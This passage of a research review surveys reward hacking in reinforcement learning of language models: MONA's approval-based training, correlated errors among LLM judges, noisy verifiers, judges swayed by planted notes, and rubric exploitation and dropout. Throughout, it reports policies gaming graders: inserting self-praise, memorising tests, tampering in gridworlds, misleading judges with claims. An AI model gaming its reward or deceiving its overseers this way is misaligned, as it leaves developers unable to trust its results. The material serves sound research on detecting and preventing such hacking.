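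| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the rate of accidental disturbance is about 6%. Most of the improvement came with the switch from ordinary rewards to short-sighted approval, but that switch changed both the feedback and the planning horizon, so the table doesn't separate their effects. Agents trained on approval of the action taken didn't go looking for the blocks, but they tampered with blocks they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks by small amounts that the detector missed.

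The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the results assume an accurate overseer. The proof also assumes that tampering raises every rating equally. Changing a scoring program to give every submission an extra point fits this assumption, but persuading a reviewer that easy tests are good doesn't, because it raises the ratings of easy tests in particular. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

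### Whether the overseer becomes the criterion author

An overseer who approves or rejects tests needs a standard for a good test. In the MONA experiment, the researchers set that standard by writing a prompt to check whether each test was valid and correct. MONA therefore does partly move authorship, because the agent wrote the criteria for the code but not the criteria for the tests. A developer who wants thorough tests has to define what counts as thorough.

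This is less work than writing the tests, though. One general prompt served every problem, and the overseer was the same model as the agent, with no special access to correct answers. The researchers also argue that judging a plan is easier than producing one, and that the method works even if the overseer doesn't recognise a hack. In the experiment, the overseer could not penalise narrow tests, but the agent still had no incentive to write them.

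A theorem in the MONA paper also shows that if approval reflects how well an expert policy would do from each point onwards, an agent that perfectly optimises MONA's objective earns at least as much reward as that expert. The overseer's knowledge therefore doesn't strictly limit how well the agent can do. The theorem requires an accurate estimate of how well the expert would do, which a real overseer may not have.

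### Losing plans that the overseer can't foresee

An agent might write a strange-looking test that later exposes a serious fault. Ordinary training can reinforce the test because of that result, but under MONA the agent gets credit only if the overseer sees the point of the test beforehand. The researchers give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

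The researchers accept this drawback. They argue that an overseer who doesn't understand a plan can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a fault in the reward, so for very capable systems it may be worth giving up both kinds of plan. A developer can also compromise by letting each step count rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but made the hack more common.

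In January 2025, MONA's creators didn't recommend it for current systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They advised better monitoring first. Later that year, METR published examples of o3 cheating, which makes that advice look less secure. An agent that writes its own tests is also one of the strongest cases for using MONA, because the outcome reward MONA gives up comes from tests of doubtful quality.

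### Optimising against the overseer

*MONA* proves that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the present situation, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

Other work shows that policies do learn this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how software environments respond, with a judge scoring the predictions. The model could raise its score by inserting praise of its own output, so the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check.

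In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), scores from a learned reward model kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation, MindEval, improved and then fell. This happened whether training covered single replies or whole conversations, and the policy exploited some of the same patterns in both, such as stacking several questions together. The single-reply result is more relevant to MONA, because shortening the horizon to one step didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

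The code step of the test-writing experiment has a similar weakness, because the agent can still write a program that memorises its tests. The researchers' post about *MONA* reports that this sometimes happened, although the penalty on long code made it a poor strategy under the final reward.

They reply that a hack confined to one step is usually easier to spot and does less damage, so developers should keep steps small enough to evaluate and combine MONA with better oversight. In a comment on the same post, a reader suggests having AI debaters argue over each proposed step in front of a human judge, who would favour steps that people can understand. The commenter concedes that a capable enough system might confuse the judge, but expects it to be harder to fool someone about a single step than about the result of a weeks-long task.

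How the overseer forms its approval also matters. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen model make the decision and used its success as the approval for the summary. Hacking returned because the agent learned to steer the frozen model through the summary's tone. For a coding agent, the equivalent mistake would be approving tests because later code passes them. Checking the tests against a known correct solution, as Code-A1 does, should be safer.

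Even a perfect overseer wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. MONA removes a training incentive, but an agent may still spend many steps pursuing a goal it acquired in earlier training. It might also arrive by chance at a harmful plan in which each step looks sensible.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, approval came from a policy that already played the game as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained on examples of play. One estimated how likely a step was to belong to intended play, and the other how likely it was to belong to a hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

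| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that the MONA researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The bottom row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, and Heath accepts that the classifiers may have been too weak to train it. Longer training could bring back either competence or hacking.

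No independent replication of the test-writing experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. Outsiders would struggle to repeat it exactly, because the researchers released code only for Camera Dropbox and kept some details of Gemini's training procedure private.

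## How independent the author of the criteria must be

In the *MONA* experiment, the overseer that scored the agent's tests was a fixed copy of the same model. Training couldn't change the copy, but the copy had the same gaps in its knowledge as the agent did at the start. Whether that counts as independent depends on which failure a developer wants to prevent, because several things about an author can be separate:

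| What is separate | Failure it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context (the author never sees the policy's work) | Criteria copied from the finished output | The author makes the same mistake unprompted |
| Weights | Training the policy also makes the author more lenient | Copies of one model share its gaps |
| Model family | Mistakes peculiar to one developer's data or design | Mistakes common to most models |
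| Information (the author has a source the policy can't shape) | Criteria that repeat the policy's guesses | The source is wrong or incomplete |
| Interests (the author gains nothing when the policy passes) | Easy criteria written for reward | Honest mistakes |
| A human author | Mistakes peculiar to language models | Assumptions that people share |

An author can have some of these without the others. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, the same weights write the rubrics and do the work, but the two jobs have different rewards. The agent hands a subtask to a new instance of itself and fixes a rubric before that instance starts. To train the rubric writing, the researchers have the agent attempt a subtask several times, and a program or an outside judge decides how well each attempt did. If attempt $i$ did better than attempt $j$ and the rubric scores them $s_i$ and $s_j$, the rubric's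 loss is

$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j),$$

where $\delta$ is the lead that the better attempt should have. With $\delta = 0.2$, an empty rubric that gives both attempts 1.00 has a loss of 0.20. A rubric that gives the success 0.90 and the failure 0.30 has no loss. The researchers chose not to reward rubrics for task success, because they expected the writing and the solving to adapt to each other and raise the scores without improving the work.

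An author whose interests are separate from the policy's can still make honest mistakes. For example, someone who believes that "03/04/2026" always means 4 March will write a wrong test.

### Authors who make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program and take a majority vote on the output. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Over a million inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers were all human, so having people write the criteria doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either.

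For the date parser, suppose two authors each write a test suite that misses 10% of faulty parsers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faulty parsers pass both suites. If the misses have a correlation of $r$, the share that passes both is

$$0.1^2 + r \times 0.1 \times 0.9.$$

With $r = 0.44$, both authors miss about 5% of faults. The second author therefore halves the number of missed faults instead of cutting it by 90%.

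Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest, and people might converge on it too.

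Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Each was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points on the larger set. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. A developer who picks the best available model from another company may therefore get less independence than they expect. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

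### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of judges reduces error only as far as the judges' errors differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the standard formula. Suppose $n$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, with an average correlation of $r$ between pairs. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

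For independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The term in brackets is the *design effect*, an idea from survey sampling, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. The panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and $r = 0.44$, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding judges hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 2.3 here.

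*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.44 when nine models from seven families judged which of two answers was better. On the paper's main task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel was equivalent to 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

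Using a judge from a different model family seems to reduce shared errors, but it leaves most of them in place, and the size of the reduction is unclear. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. His most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling shop products, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

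People did better in Kohli's data, where ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The comparison favours people, though, because the majority of 100 human labels defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

The number of effective votes is only a rough guide. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives an exact ratio for raw errors only when every judge's errors have the same variance. An average over ordinary cases also can't show how often the whole panel fails on the unusual cases that a policy finds in training. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.3, the scores are the same as if the answer really were 0.3 better. Looking for disagreement among the judges won't detect such an error, so the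 developer needs evidence from outside the panel.

Searching for high scores makes shared errors worse. If a developer generates $K$ answers and keeps the one the panel scores highest, Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the panel overrates that answer grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$. The actual error may be smaller, but the bound explains why a panel that is accurate on typical answers may be less accurate on the selected one.

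All these studies measured judges, but whoever writes the criteria has to think of a requirement before seeing anyone break it. Models writing criteria also seem likely to miss the same requirements, since sampling more rubrics didn't help the models in RubricBench.

### Self-preference

Language models tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges, a bias called *self-preference*. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge is enough to avoid it. Nine judges marked answers from a range of other models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

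Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model. When they used one model's answers as the key for marking others, this overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

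To judge how independent a possible author is from the policy, a developer can give both the same questions with known answers and measure how often they make the same mistakes. The developer can learn more from this than from checking whether the two have different names.

Some evidence also favours scorers related to the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models used in training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Those built from a different model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, chose well between finished answers but gave worse results in training. The experiment did not separate the two differences, so the prompts may have caused the whole effect.

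Goel and colleagues found the opposite in a different kind of training. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 datasets, and the strong model gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. The supervisor in that study supplied answers to imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning it scores the policy's own attempts, so neither result shows which author would write better criteria.

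### Random errors and repeated errors

Training can tolerate many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed all the results for a group of attempts together, with probability $p$. With Qwen3 8B, the final score stayed within about one point of training on clean results up to $p = 0.20$, and within about two points at $p = 0.30$. The 95% interval at 0.20 runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger.

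A reversed group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but most groups push it in the right one. If $A$ is the adjustment an attempt would get from clean results, its average adjustment is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At $p = 0.20$, training still moves in the right direction on average, at 60% of the strength.

This calculation holds only if the verifier's errors are unrelated to what the policy does. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any date parser that returns 1 January when it can't read a date. Perhaps only 2% of attempts do this at first, so the verifier looks accurate. But those attempts earn full reward every time, so training makes them more common. The policy couldn't learn to exploit random errors this way, because no particular kind of attempt would trigger them reliably.

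Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference on arithmetic problems with known answers. Moderate random errors slowed training without much effect on the final result. So did rejecting correct answers written in a particular format, because the model learned to use another format. Accepting wrong answers in a predictable way did lasting damage:

- When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. The model then had little reason to improve.
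- When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving too early.
- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote Python-like code, invented the output, and ended with almost no correct answers.

The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer led to collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, even though the error rate was higher.

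A judge's mistakes can also shape a policy. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes trained models that refused questions they could answer because the judge had wrongly treated that kind of answer as doubtful. A jury of models didn't remove the effect, since its members made the same mistake.

A verifier's errors can also cluster among the attempts that training compares with each other. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups, each with eight answers to the same maths problem. The verifier's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by the design-effect formula eight answers carried as much information as 1.70 independent answers. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Part of the correlation may reflect problem difficulty, which Xin did not separate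 from answer form.

But clustered errors are not necessarily the most harmful. If a verifier rejects a group of eight correct answers because they all contain square roots, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments with 10% noise, errors shared by a whole group did less harm than errors drawn separately for each attempt. Qwen3 8B ended at 88.4% with clean results, 88.3% when results were reversed for whole groups, and 86.3% when they were reversed for single attempts. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs.

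Plesner and colleagues resampled the errors each time a problem came up, so no wrong behaviour earned a reward reliably. By contrast, a rubric author closely related to the policy may overlook the same requirement as the policy in every rubric. The policy could then fail that requirement every time without losing any reward.

### A judge that answers before it reads

Withholding information from a judge can matter more than changing the model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The answer format kept accuracy low by suppressing reasoning. Over training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

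Judges from other families accepted many of the same wrong answers. In the mildest of three runs, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Telling a judge to work out the answer itself and compare didn't help, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%.

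A judge that commits to its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. Zhou also used this procedure as the training reward, and false acceptances stayed at zero.

A judge with the same weights as the policy can thus provide a useful check if its answer doesn't depend on the policy's. But the experiment made this unusually easy, because the judge could solve most of the problems that the policy got wrong with its reasoning suppressed. A judge that can't solve the problem gains much less from answering independently, and many rubric tasks have no single answer to match. A criterion author can work independently in a similar way by writing the criteria before reading any of the policy's work.

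### The agent's own account

A judge of long tasks usually reads the record of what the agent did. That record includes explanations that can mislead the judge, such as the claim of "backward compatibility" on one of the impossible coding tasks. Giving the judge tools to check such claims may not solve the problem.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case, two judges confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, but the judge that had read the note still failed the run.

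In 67–75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge found the right answer and then deferred to the note. Those judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated longer. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and made the judges ignore some notes that would have corrected a mistake.

The 40% figure is too high for an agent that only claims success, because the note came from a supposed expert. When Brown and colleagues inserted the note into the record as one of the agent's own turns, it had about half the effect. On four of the five datasets, judges were also easier to persuade that good work had failed than that bad work had succeeded. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, the setting closest to a coding agent defending its work.

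A developer could remove the agent's explanations and give the judge only the original request, the criteria and the finished work. But the record of the agent's work can reveal cheating, such as an edited test. Zhou's result suggests a compromise in which the judge commits to a verdict on the finished work before reading the record for signs of misconduct.

### Deciding which criteria a program can check

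Whoever writes the criteria often also decides how to apply them. A program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate requires judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models from three companies to sort 832 such requirements, most from instructions, regulations and an agent's operating rules.

The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On regulations, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Of 231 regulatory requirements, Llama-3.1-70B classified 145 as checkable by a program, and GPT-4o classified 41.

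On the operating rules of an AI agent, the four models disagreed less, but all tended to misclassify matters of judgement as mechanical. GPT-4o did so for 71% of the rules that needed judgement, and Claude Opus, which made this mistake least often, did so for 29%. Such rules often refer to a named field, such as whether the system logged a customer's consent, so they look easier to check than they are. This mistake is more dangerous than the reverse, because a program then approves the work and nobody refers it to a judge.

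When all four models agreed that a program could check a requirement, they were right 97% of the time on regulations but 83% of the time on the agent's rules. Comparing the labels with another model's didn't help either, because greater agreement didn't mean that more of the requirements were checkable. Rhodes therefore writes the proposed check and tests it. The check must read only data that the agent can't edit, its result must change when that data changes, and it must still work when the record is reworded. This rejects many unsuitable checks, but also some good ones.

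Language models supplied most of the classifications counted as correct in this study, so the accuracy figures are uncertain. A person also sorted 53 financial rules without seeing the models' labels, and agreement was again low, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.48.

### The training run that would settle the question

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a policy on criteria from a related author. A suitable experiment would change only how closely the author is related to the policy, which is difficult because two authors usually differ in skill too.

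A crossed design could deal with this. Take two model families, X and Y, and train a policy from each on criteria from a frozen author of each family. Let $Q(P, A)$ be the score on held-out tests of policy $P$ after training on author $A$'s criteria. The effect of relatedness is

$$\frac{Q(X,X)+Q(Y,Y)-Q(X,Y)-Q(Y,X)}{2}.$$

Each author appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a general difference in skill cancels out, as does any difference between the policies. Suppose policy X scores 60 with its own family's author and 64 with the other, while policy Y scores 66 with its own family's author and 65 with the other. Policy X's scores alone would suggest that a related author lowers the score by 4 points. The crossed estimate is 1.5 points, and the other 2.5 points come from the greater skill of the author from Y's family.

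All four authors would need to get the same prompts and reference material and write the same number of criteria, and a judge from a third model family could do all the marking. Detecting small differences would require several runs of each combination. Repeating the experiment with authors that share in the policy's reward would then show how much separate interests add.

No published training run seems to have used this design by October 2026. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes close by comparing rubrics from the policy with rubrics from Kimi, but Kimi is far larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy, so the rubric writer's skill and its relatedness to the policy changed together. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of rubric writers has the same problem. Code-A1's two models came from the same checkpoint. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) crosses several policies with separate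 frozen judges, but it varies the judges' capability and their lead over the policy without testing relatedness.

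## Whether a separately written rubric stays valid under training

Even if an independent author writes a rubric that the policy can neither read nor change, the judge may still credit answers that don't meet the criteria, and the criteria may omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured these two problems separately.

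### Four training runs and an outside panel

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained it on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. The policy received only the prompt, and a judge scored its answers with the usual weighted formula. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

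A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel had no part in training. On the untrained policy's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

### The exploitation rate

The researchers compared versions of the policy 25 training steps apart. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge accepts it now but didn't accept it 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

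$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

Suppose the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. The panel unanimously rejects four, splits on one and unanimously accepts five. The exploitation rate is 40%, because a split verdict doesn't count as a rejection. If the four rejected criteria had twice the weight of the others, the rate would be 8/14, or 57%.

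| Prompts | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were therefore false credit. The exploitation rate can rise either because false credit grows or because real improvements run out, and the second clearly contributed. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, still well above its starting point, while the weak judge's score kept rising. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

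Results were similar on HealthBench, where another model, GPT-4.1, graded responses using physicians' rubrics. The weak-judge policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. The strong-judge policy peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

### How the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

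| Type of error | Share | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer gave several relevant examples, but the criterion required at least three, each with an explanation |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer made a recommendation but left out the required reason for it |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer named a related concept instead of the one required |

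The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training.

The judges made these errors even though they were instructed to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. A rubric writer can help by splitting compound criteria, as RubricArmor, the method that attacks and repairs rubrics before training, already does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues require each criterion to check a single requirement and to state the facts the judge needs.

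A real judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which ones a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the judge's score. An answer received a bonus of 0.5 if it had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with four biases each, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training raised this to 47.4 without the bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

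The policy found a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following data, it began exploiting a preference for certain words at about step 116 and a preference for self-praise at about step 478. A developer who watches only early training could miss a bias that the policy exploits later. The bonus was large, so these runs probably exaggerate the damage an ordinary bias would do.

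### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no outside judge. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

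$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \bigl[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). If $\ell$ is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap nearer zero means that the policy, without seeing the rubric, has become more likely to write the answers it would write if it could see it.

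This is a sensible target because the policy did far better with the rubric in its prompt. The panel gave the medical model 0.75 with the rubric even before training, about twice the best score the model reached without the rubric in its prompt when trained with the weak judge.

In the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, near the point where the panel's score peaked, but the judge's own score showed no sign of that peak.

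Using the gap to decide when to stop training would have helped only slightly in these runs. In the medical weak-judge runs with three sizes of policy, stopping where the gap peaked would have given up at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with between 0.45% and 1.81% for stopping where the judge's score peaked. Using the gap also means assuming that the rubric describes a good answer, so it can't reveal a missing criterion.

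### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the final version trained under the strong judge. The panel judged both models' answers to 500 prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

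| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The original model also won overall in the other three runs. Training with the strong judge roughly halved the loss in the medical runs and reduced it further in science, but even the best of the four trained models won only 37.6% of its comparisons.

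Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

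With those weights, the improvement on required content added about 13.4 points of reward (0.902 × 14.9). Failing every criterion about errors and unwanted content would have removed only about 4.4 points (0.086 × 51.6). The rubric penalised false statements so lightly that adding more material was worthwhile even if some of it was wrong.

Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the content criteria and contained more false claims. But meeting those criteria had almost no correlation with the *share* of claims that were false (−0.008), so the policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it wrote more.

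The judges without a rubric still used a standard that the researchers wrote. They rated conciseness separately and were told to mark a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They also scored factual correctness by counting errors, so an answer three times as long would score lower at the same error rate. A patient may well care about the number of false statements, but some of the original model's advantage comes from this choice of standard.

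The result was milder on HealthBench prompts. Among prompts with a clear majority both with and without the rubric, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82% of RubricHub prompts. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content, but the policy never trained on them, so the milder result doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

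The evidence about rubric design is correlational. A direct test would train the same policy on the same criteria with, say, 30% of the weight on avoiding errors. A developer could also add missing criteria during training, as dynamic rubrics do, or attack the rubric before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the same 7-billion-parameter model provides some indirect evidence for attacking the rubric first. The best competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval than RubricArmor (40.0% against 39.6%), but a lower one after correction for length (31.9% against 33.6%).

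### Withholding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) worry that a policy can learn a shortcut for meeting a common criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to satisfy "well-organized", and then earn the same reward on thousands of prompts.

To prevent this, they remove a new random share of each prompt's criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and always keep at least three. With 50% dropout, the tidy summary is rewarded on only about half the steps. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

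The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, again using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the policies every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard and on research questions from ResearchQA that weren't in the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Measure | HealthBench-Hard, no dropout | HealthBench-Hard, 50% dropout | ResearchQA, no dropout | ResearchQA, 50% dropout |
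|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Its average score over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria that only the training judge accepted | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Reward on the training prompts | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak. By step 600 on ResearchQA, the ordinary policy had fallen 21.5 points from its best score, and the policy with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data. But a developer who stopped both runs at their best point would have gained much less from dropout.

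The method needs no extra calls to the judge and hardly changed the reward on the training prompts, though the researchers didn't measure the effect on reward for new prompts of the same kind. Removing too much does harm. With 60% dropout, the medical score fell half a point below the ordinary policy's.

A rubric often states one requirement in several ways, so when one criterion is removed, a near-copy may still reward the same behavior. If two criteria duplicate each other and each is independently removed with a 50% chance, at least one survives 75% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that groups similar criteria and removes them together, lowers that chance to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the researchers' comparisons.

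Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated only one set-up, 50% dropout on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and its two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The policy without dropout averaged 23.2%, so the gain disappeared in the second run. The 3.1-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than any of the reported medical gains, which is a reason for caution about single-run results. The ResearchQA gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the largest model are more convincing.

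It is also unclear why dropout works. Before the training algorithm rescales the scores within each group, removing criteria at random adds noise to the update without changing its average direction. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of tricks. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If they are right, tricks still raise the score on average, which would fit the continued decline.

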